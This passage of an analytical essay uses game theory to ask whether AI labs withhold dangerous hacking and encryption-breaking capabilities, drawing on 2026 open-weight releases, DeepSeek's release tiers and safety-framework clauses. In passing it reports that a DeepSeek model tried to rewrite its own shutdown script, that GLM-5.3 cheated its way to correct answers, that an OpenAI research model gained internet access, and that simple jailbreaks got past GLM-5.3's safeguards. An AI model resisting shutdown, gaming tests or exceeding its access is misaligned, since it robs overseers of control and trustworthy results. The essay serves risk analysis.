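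The delay was still useful. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But attackers can exploit a flaw until users install the repair, and the open model has made it harder to protect users in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

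### Did weaker models get there first?

Some commentators think the secrecy had failed long before August. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, says that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle achieved results comparable to those of Mythos Preview within weeks by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same software. Aisle compared this to having "a thousand adequate detectives" instead of a brilliant one who must guess where to look. The Japanese developer Sakana AI also reported that Fugu, a system that coordinates several models, matched Mythos. R Street concludes that a company can restrict a model but not a capability. Uren (2026) made a similar argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

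A lab may assume that nobody else can do what its model does because no other single model can. That reasoning is weak, because several ordinary models together might find the same flaws. If they can, the capability was partly public before the lab decided whether to withhold it. This resembles the earlier case in which an attacker combines code published by one lab with data published by another.

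But Mythos Preview was dangerous because it could both find flaws and chain several of them into a working attack without help, and R Street does not show that the groups of weaker models did the chaining. The firms also searched software in which Mythos had already found flaws. Someone who knows that a program contains a serious flaw has good reason to keep looking and spending money, whereas someone without that knowledge must choose among thousands of programs that may contain none. R Street gives no figures for false alarms, although large groups of weaker models might produce many.

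The people who did this were security specialists, who know how to divide up a search and check the results, unlike many of the criminals a lab worries about. The firms also have a commercial interest in these comparisons. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports Aisle's further claim that its agents outperform Mythos in several tests, which also promotes those agents. A fairer comparison would give both systems unfamiliar software and measure the flaws found, false alarms, working attacks and cost.

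Based on R Street's evidence, Anthropic's restraint probably did little to stop skilled teams from finding some of the same flaws, but it may still have kept unskilled attackers from getting a tool that does all the work for them.

### Equal scores, unequal danger

A closed and an open model with the same score can differ greatly in how much harm they do. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban customers, but it cannot do either once people have downloaded the weights. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind its closed rivals on cyber and biology tasks, but that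 it refused none of the hazardous ones.

Open models can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable.

Other differences make an open model less dangerous than its score suggests. Defenders have had some months to prepare by the time it arrives, and its score may be inflated. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from tests by the security firm Irregular.

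The measured delays are also biased, because they leave out withheld methods that have never appeared in the open. Occasionally a withheld method comes to light much later. In 1974, researchers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the technique in 1990, and IBM disclosed its earlier knowledge in 1994. The technique had stayed secret for 16 years, even though many capable people were looking for ways to attack ciphers. Delays between AI models are a fair guide to how soon a general ability will spread, because every developer is trying to improve the same things, but they are a much poorer guide for a specific trick that other labs have no reason to look for.

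### Publication, discovery and copying

A capability can spread when the lab that has it publishes it, another lab discovers it independently, or somebody copies it. A copier might steal the weights or train a new model on an existing model's answers (distillation). The two-lab table directly covers only labs A and B's choice of whether to publish, although their other choices affect how quickly discovery and copying happen.

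A developer can distill a model only if it can use that model. The White House and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distillation. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House wrote that distilled models can look comparable to the original on selected tests but do not reproduce its full performance. Lebovic, who quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), thinks this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. If Lebovic is right, a lab that withholds its weights but sells access to everyone still lets others copy a good part of the capability.

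Anthropic largely prevented copying from Mythos Preview by restricting it to selected partners, but GLM-5.3 still came close to it within five months. This suggests that Z.ai developed much of the capability itself. Axios reports that the company trained the model by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai could still have copied from closed models on general sale.

Independent discovery tends to come sooner when more labs work on a problem. Suppose each outside lab has a 5 per cent chance per month of finding and publishing the attack method, independently of the others. With one such lab, the method has a 74 per cent chance of staying secret for six months. With ten, the chance is under 5 per cent. News that A and B have such a method could raise each outside lab's monthly chance.

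### How quick discovery changes the game

In the two-lab table, h is the harm from publication compared with lasting secrecy. If an outsider will publish the method anyway, A and B can prevent only the harm that would occur before then, and this smaller harm is their effective h. The rest of the harm lowers all four payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their choice.

This example keeps the gains from the original prisoner's dilemma, 8 for a lone publisher and 4 for each lab if both publish, but the method does more harm. Once public, it harms each lab by 0.5 a month until network operators have replaced the vulnerable equipment, 20 months from now. Immediate publication therefore harms each lab by 10 in total. The table leaves out the unavoidable harm, so R is 0 in every row.

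| Outsider publishes after | Effective h | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months or more | 10 | −2 | −10 | −6 | Stag hunt, 67% trust needed |
| 18 months | 9 | −1 | −9 | −5 | Stag hunt, 80% trust needed |
| 12 months | 6 | 2 | −6 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 months | 3 | 5 | −3 | 1 | Deadlock |

The labs are in a stag hunt if the outsider needs more than 16 months to discover the method, in a prisoner's dilemma if it needs between 8 and 16, and in a deadlock if it needs less than 8. Reassurance can therefore be enough to keep a method secret when discovery is slow, but not when it is faster. In the deadlock in the last row, the labs don't want a pact. The public may still want one, because if the total damage is a hundred times what each lab counts, six months of secrecy would prevent damage worth 300.

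When both gains are 3, as in the earlier stag hunt, the game changes directly from a stag hunt to deadlock, with no prisoner's dilemma in between. If the harm is 5, this happens once more than two fifths of the harm is unavoidable.

The value of a six-month delay depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose A and B warn the network operators privately, and the operators can replace the equipment in seven months instead of 20. If the total harm from immediate publication is still 10, a six-month delay now prevents six sevenths of it. The effective h is 8.6, and the game is a stag hunt again, although each lab needs about 88 per cent trust in the other. If the operators start work only when the method becomes public, secrecy postpones the same harm, and the effective h is close to zero. Programmes like Glasswing therefore reduce the damage and also give labs a stronger reason to stay silent.

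Quick discovery by rivals can also raise the net gain from publishing. In the earlier embargo example, a leading lab gained 4 in credit from a paper but lost 6 by helping rivals catch up. If the rivals would soon find the method themselves, that loss might fall to 3. The lab would then gain a net 1 by publishing and would no longer have a commercial reason for secrecy.

If labs A and B each treat the other's publication as certain, they end up in the worse equilibrium of the stag hunt. Only releases that A and B cannot influence should lower the effective h, such as those of a lab that would publish whatever they do. The measured delays don't separate these releases from ones the labs could influence. The delays depend partly on when Moonshot and Z.ai choose to release their weights, and Z.ai's two-week pause suggests that such choices can change.

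## Whether labs hold back when others do

Moonshot and Z.ai may each take the other's releases into account, and the games give different predictions about how. Suppose lab B announces that it will withhold the attack method, and lab A believes it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, A publishes and gets 3, instead of the −1 it would get if B published too. In the stag hunt with a gain of 3 and a harm of 5, A also withholds, because withholding now gives it 0 and publishing gives it −2. In the harmony game, A withholds, as it would have done whatever B announced.

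| Game | What A does if B withholds | What A does if B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Publishes | Publishes |
| Stag hunt | Withholds | Publishes |
| Harmony | Withholds | Withholds |

If both labs withhold their research, an observer can rule out a one-round prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, but not a repeated prisoner's dilemma between patient labs. The observer also cannot tell whether the labs are in a stag hunt or in harmony if nobody breaks the restraint, as with the recombinant DNA moratorium. A lab that publishes after its rival has promised restraint may be in a stag hunt but not believe the promise.

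Written policies can fill part of this gap, because a lab can use them to state how it would respond to a release that has not happened yet.

### DeepSeek's release tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. Under the policy, whether DeepSeek releases a model's weights depends on what other developers have already released. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company compares each new model with existing open-weight models and with the frontier (the most capable models anywhere), separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that trails the frontier on average could still lead in one of these areas.

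| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to that model or above it, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis and three further conditions |
| L3 | At the frontier or above it | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

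A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. An L2 release requires strict safety measures, tests without guardrails and explicit approval from a new ethics committee, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek prefers measures that still work after release, and it must also consider releasing the model in stages. L3 releases also need the committee's approval, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

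DeepSeek tests its models without guardrails because the filters on its website do not come with the downloaded weights. It commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to test one of its models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

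The boundary between L1 and L2 works like a player's strategy in a stag hunt. DeepSeek needs only its ordinary assessment to release a model if another developer has already released a more capable open one, but otherwise it must meet the stricter conditions. A lab would want to release the model in both cases if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, and in neither if it were in a harmony game.

However, the policy is only a few days old, and rivals will find it hard to check. The committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's own departments, although it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Other labs will see which weights DeepSeek releases, but not how close it came to a red line. 刘 (2026), in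 *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts more generally whether AI companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit.

### Does the rule hold the line or raise it?

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 70 on a test of hacking ability and the frontier model scores 90. DeepSeek builds a model that scores 78, so it falls in L2. The model passes the red-line analysis, the committee approves it and DeepSeek releases the weights. The strongest open model now scores 78, so a later model that scores 77 falls in L1, although it would have been in L2 a few weeks earlier.

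There is a good argument for this, because an attacker who can already download the model that scores 78 gains little from one that scores 77. But the argument assumes that the score captures everything that makes a model dangerous. If the later model runs on an ordinary laptop and the earlier one needs a room full of chips, far more criminals could use the later one, even though it scores lower.

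Other developers' releases also move the boundary. If a careless company releases a model at 88, every DeepSeek model below 88 falls into L1, the lowest tier. This tier follows the weakest-link rule because the most open developer determines how much DeepSeek can release without special approval.

The upper boundary can also move. If closed developers advance from 90 to 100, a model at 92 drops from L3 to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to show a safety margin for it. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek measures the frontier by closed models that customers can reach through an API, so a model that a closed lab keeps to itself would presumably not count. By holding back its strongest model, a closed lab would then keep the threshold for DeepSeek's strictest tier from rising, whether or not DeepSeek wanted to do the same.

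A lab that compares each release only with the one before may also reach, in small steps, a level it would not have jumped to directly. Suppose that two labs each lose 1 for every point above 70, and that a lab gains 3 from each new release it makes. Neither lab would go straight from 70 to 78, because it would lose 8 to gain 3. But a release at 72 loses it only 2. If the labs take turns releasing models at 72, 74, 76 and 78, each gains 6 and loses 8. Each release leaves the lab that makes it 1 better off but takes 2 from the other lab, so both end up worse off than if they had stopped at 70.

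A fixed red line would stop this climb. If DeepSeek set one at 75, it could release the model at 74 but not the one at 78. The protection is weaker in L1, where DeepSeek does not need a red-line analysis. Once another company had released a model at 88, DeepSeek could release one at 85 after only the ordinary assessment.

程 also mentions that when DeepSeek estimates a risk, it must record both the new model's marginal contribution and the cumulative contribution. In the example, the marginal harm is 2 at every step, while the cumulative harm grows to 8. A committee could approve all four releases if it looked only at the marginal harm, but might stop halfway if it looked at the cumulative harm. The tiers' effect on DeepSeek will depend on which figure its committee takes more seriously and whether DeepSeek keeps its red lines unchanged when competitors cross them.

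### Moonshot's cut in hacking ability

Moonshot had announced a narrower limit six weeks earlier. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training but kept general coding tasks.

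Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model becoming steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as it received more training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises, and removed both.

It then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. The version trained on the full data succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the version meant for release on 81.0 per cent.

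The cut doubles the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but helps less against an attacker who can try more than one flaw. If successes are independent, an attacker with two flaws to try has a 99 per cent chance of exploiting at least one with the unfiltered model and 96 per cent with the filtered one. The released model is still better at exploiting flaws than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models, because Moonshot used an internal test.

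Removing the data still has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, according to UK AISI. Moonshot had reason to know this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when British and American government testers examined it earlier in the year. Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the best closed models. It failed all 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, while the most capable models in the comparison solved 20 on average. NIST, the American standards institute that published the results, described them as preliminary. Moonshot later released the weights under a licence that the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* described as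 restrictive, though a licence is unlikely to deter criminals.

Moonshot's aim, like DeepSeek's tiers, depends on other developers. Maier reports that the company justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If closed developers stopped releasing more capable models, Moonshot could match the ones already public, but surpassing them would break its rule.

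One company's restraint could also make the other's rule stricter. Suppose K3.1 Pro is the strongest open model for cyberattacks and DeepSeek uses Moonshot's test. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 would then be in L2, because it beats K3.1 Pro's 81.0. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version, the same model would have been in L1.

The restraint seems to have done Moonshot little commercial harm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of practical coding, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Most software developers want a model that programs well and have no use for one that is expert at cyberattacks. Moonshot gave up a capability that probably brought it few customers while keeping one that brings it many, and a lab in a harmony game would do the same. Its restraint would face a harder test if it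 could make its model safer only by making it worse at ordinary programming.

### China's draft export controls

In the week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI tools for hacking. AsiaOne reports that the draft rules would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restrict tools that help find software flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. It was still open for public comment in late October.

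The effect on publication depends on whether officials treat posting weights publicly as an export. If they do, a penalty would lower a Chinese lab's gain from publishing whether or not a rival had published first. A penalty of 5 would turn both the original prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt into harmony games. In the dilemma, v1 would fall from 8 to 3 and v2 from 4 to −1. In the stag hunt, both gains would fall from 3 to −2.

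The published draft cannot have caused Moonshot's decision to filter its data, because the company could hardly have removed the data, trained the model, run the comparison and announced the results in a week. But Moonshot may have known that controls were coming, or expected them after a summer of concern about AI and hacking.

If the controls take effect, they may help show whether developers outside China are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Amazon, which has an open-weight model called Ergo, would know that its Chinese competitors could no longer release certain tools. In a stag hunt, this would give Amazon more reason to withhold its own versions. In a prisoner's dilemma, Amazon would see a chance to win the users that the Chinese developers had given up.

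### When safeguards depend on competitors

American and British labs addressed their rivals' conduct in their safety frameworks before DeepSeek did. These frameworks specify the protections a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of ability, including security against the theft of its weights. The clauses below cover what happens if a competitor lacks these protections.

| Framework and version | Clause about competitors |
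|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Google's adoption of some protections may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |

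All three companies followed the reasoning in the two-lab table. Once a rival has exposed the public to a danger, a careful lab still bears the burden of its safeguards but can prevent little of the harm. Anthropic explicitly gave this reason. It also promised that if it ever used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

OpenAI attached more conditions. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements", but said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Confirming the change guards against a mistake like that of the French physicists in 1939, who relied on a false news story.

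The promise to stay ahead of the other developer limits a collapse in safeguards but does not prevent one. Suppose five labs all have safeguards of strength 10, and one of them drops to 4. The others could then drop to 5 without breaking the promise. If the first lab later fell to 2, they could follow it to 3. The other labs' safeguards would stay just above those of the least careful lab, which is only a slight improvement on the weakest-link rule.

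The clauses also allow a lab to lower its safeguards without requiring it to, so a company can include one to keep its options open without expecting to use it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses cover only a fall in standards, and neither obliges the company to strengthen its safeguards when a competitor does better. Google DeepMind's wording could work in both directions, since the company described some measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and wider adoption would give it a reason to adopt them as well.

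In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised its policy to separate the measures it would take whatever others did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt together. A company would draw this distinction if it saw some precautions as a harmony game and the rest as a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's clause may not last either, as Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules.

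### The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading labs slowed the training of new models in the autumn of 2026, which may show whether one responds to the other. OpenAI was first. 刘 reports that it announced on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and says it happened because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

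On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. 刘 adds that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to gain time for better safeguards. 程 writes that the two companies announced on the same day that they were slowing down.

The reasons the companies gave do not mention any bargain, although the timing of their announcements, all on the same day, suggests coordination. OpenAI stopped because of an incident in its own laboratory, without waiting for other labs to stop, and resumed once it had dealt with the incident. This looks like the behavior of a lab whose own losses are enough to justify a pause, rather than that of a lab in a stag hunt, which would wait for others to join.

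Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. A lab that saw its rival's caution as a chance to get ahead would probably not have postponed its own next model, so the delay is evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma model. But OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days and ended well before November, so Anthropic had little to exploit. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI's example, or it may have found similar problems in its own models.

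Amodei's proposal doesn't settle which game the labs are in either. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a speed limit if it were enforced, and a lab in a stag hunt would welcome one as a way to learn that others meant to slow down. Only the lab in the dilemma would speed up again if it discovered that nobody would punish it, even if every rival kept to the limit.

### The encryption findings

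The clearest recent case of labs withholding a finished result concerns encryption. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries that affect the security of some encryption systems now in use. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to move to newer standards the same day. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed, but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the government's assessment that the advances do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat.

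Anthropic had treated an earlier discovery differently. On 28 July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, it published an attack that effectively halved the strength of the keys in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to protect, and its designers withdrew it the next day. Publication probably prevented harm by keeping a weak method out of the standard. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic also disclosed a theoretical attack on next-generation encryption, which it said nobody could yet use in practice.

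The difference in harm is enough to explain the difference in conduct. For HAWK, h was close to zero or even negative, and Anthropic gained credit by publishing. For encryption that protects banks and private messages, h is enormous, and much of the harm would fall on companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose services depend on secure connections. If publishing were worth 3 to such a company and a public attack would do it 100 in harm, it would do better to withhold if it saw more than a 3 per cent chance that the others would withhold too.

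The eight signatures are weaker evidence of mutual restraint than they seem. Prince's company learned of the findings in a briefing, so at least one of the eight may have had no findings of its own to withhold. The NSA did not say how many labs had made the discoveries, or whether any two had made the same one. If only one lab had found a particular weakness, it did not keep quiet in response to a rival's silence.

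According to the NSA, the companies came forward with their findings, and the joint statement then backed official guidance. This resembles the American arrangement of 1940, in which a body everyone recognised brought the participants together. Officials may have asked the companies to keep the details secret, or the companies may have decided to before contacting anyone. Prince's "can't" suggests some obligation, but he did not say to whom.

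The warning could help other researchers find the weakness. Prince named RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, the two methods behind most secure connections on the internet, as the systems administrators should worry about, so other researchers now know that there is something to find and where to look. Suppose that outsiders together have a 2 per cent chance per month of discovering the weakness without a public warning, and 6 per cent after one. If organisations would take five years to upgrade without the warning, the secret has a 30 per cent chance of lasting until they finish. With the warning, it has the same chance of lasting about 20 months, so the warning is worthwhile only if it persuades organisations to finish sooner than that.

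Upgrading will not remove the danger completely. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A software flaw becomes nearly harmless once every user has installed the fix, but an attack on today's encryption would still expose messages recorded years before. The labs therefore have reason to stay silent for as long as those messages remain sensitive. Sabin and Olson point out that foreign states have a strong incentive to steal an algorithm for such an attack in the meantime, and the labs' restraint towards one another does not protect against theft.

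### Regulation, public pressure and shared alarm

Between August and December 2026, three Chinese developers became more careful about releasing weights. Z.ai held its model back for two weeks, Moonshot filtered its training data and DeepSeek introduced its tiers. In a stag hunt, each company's caution would encourage the others to follow. But all three also faced the same government, critics and news, so they may have been responding to those rather than to one another.

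Labs can often make similar changes at about the same time without influencing one another. Suppose an alarming incident gives each of five labs a 60 per cent chance of tightening its rules within a month, and each decides independently. At least two will do so in 91 per cent of such cases. An observer who noticed only those two might conclude that one had followed the other.

Regulation seems to have influenced DeepSeek's policy. Its four risk areas nearly match the four systemic risks singled out in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), and the code also uses the idea of a safety margin. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek also drew on red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The company may just have borrowed good ideas, but a developer that wants European customers and expects new controls at home has reason to write such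 a policy even if no competitor has one.

Public criticism probably affected the timing of the policy more than its substance. Concordia AI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's model on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. DeepSeek had commissioned the evaluation itself, and it probably did not design its tiers and set up a committee in the week after the results came out.

Shared alarm is the most plausible common cause of the limits on hacking. Moonshot's announcement, the draft export controls and the encryption warning all followed months of cyberattacks and of models that could break into systems with little help. Such alarm raises every lab's h at the same time, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The alarm may therefore lead labs to respond to one another, so evidence of a common cause does not rule out mutual influence.

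It would be easier to tell why DeepSeek and Moonshot hold back if another developer stopped doing so than if everyone continued. Suppose that developer released open weights that matched the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lowest tier would then cover nearly everything it could build in that area, and Moonshot could release an equally capable model without extending the frontier. If both then relaxed their limits, it would show that their earlier caution had depended on what others did. If they kept their limits, the law or their own fear of the harm would be the better explanation.
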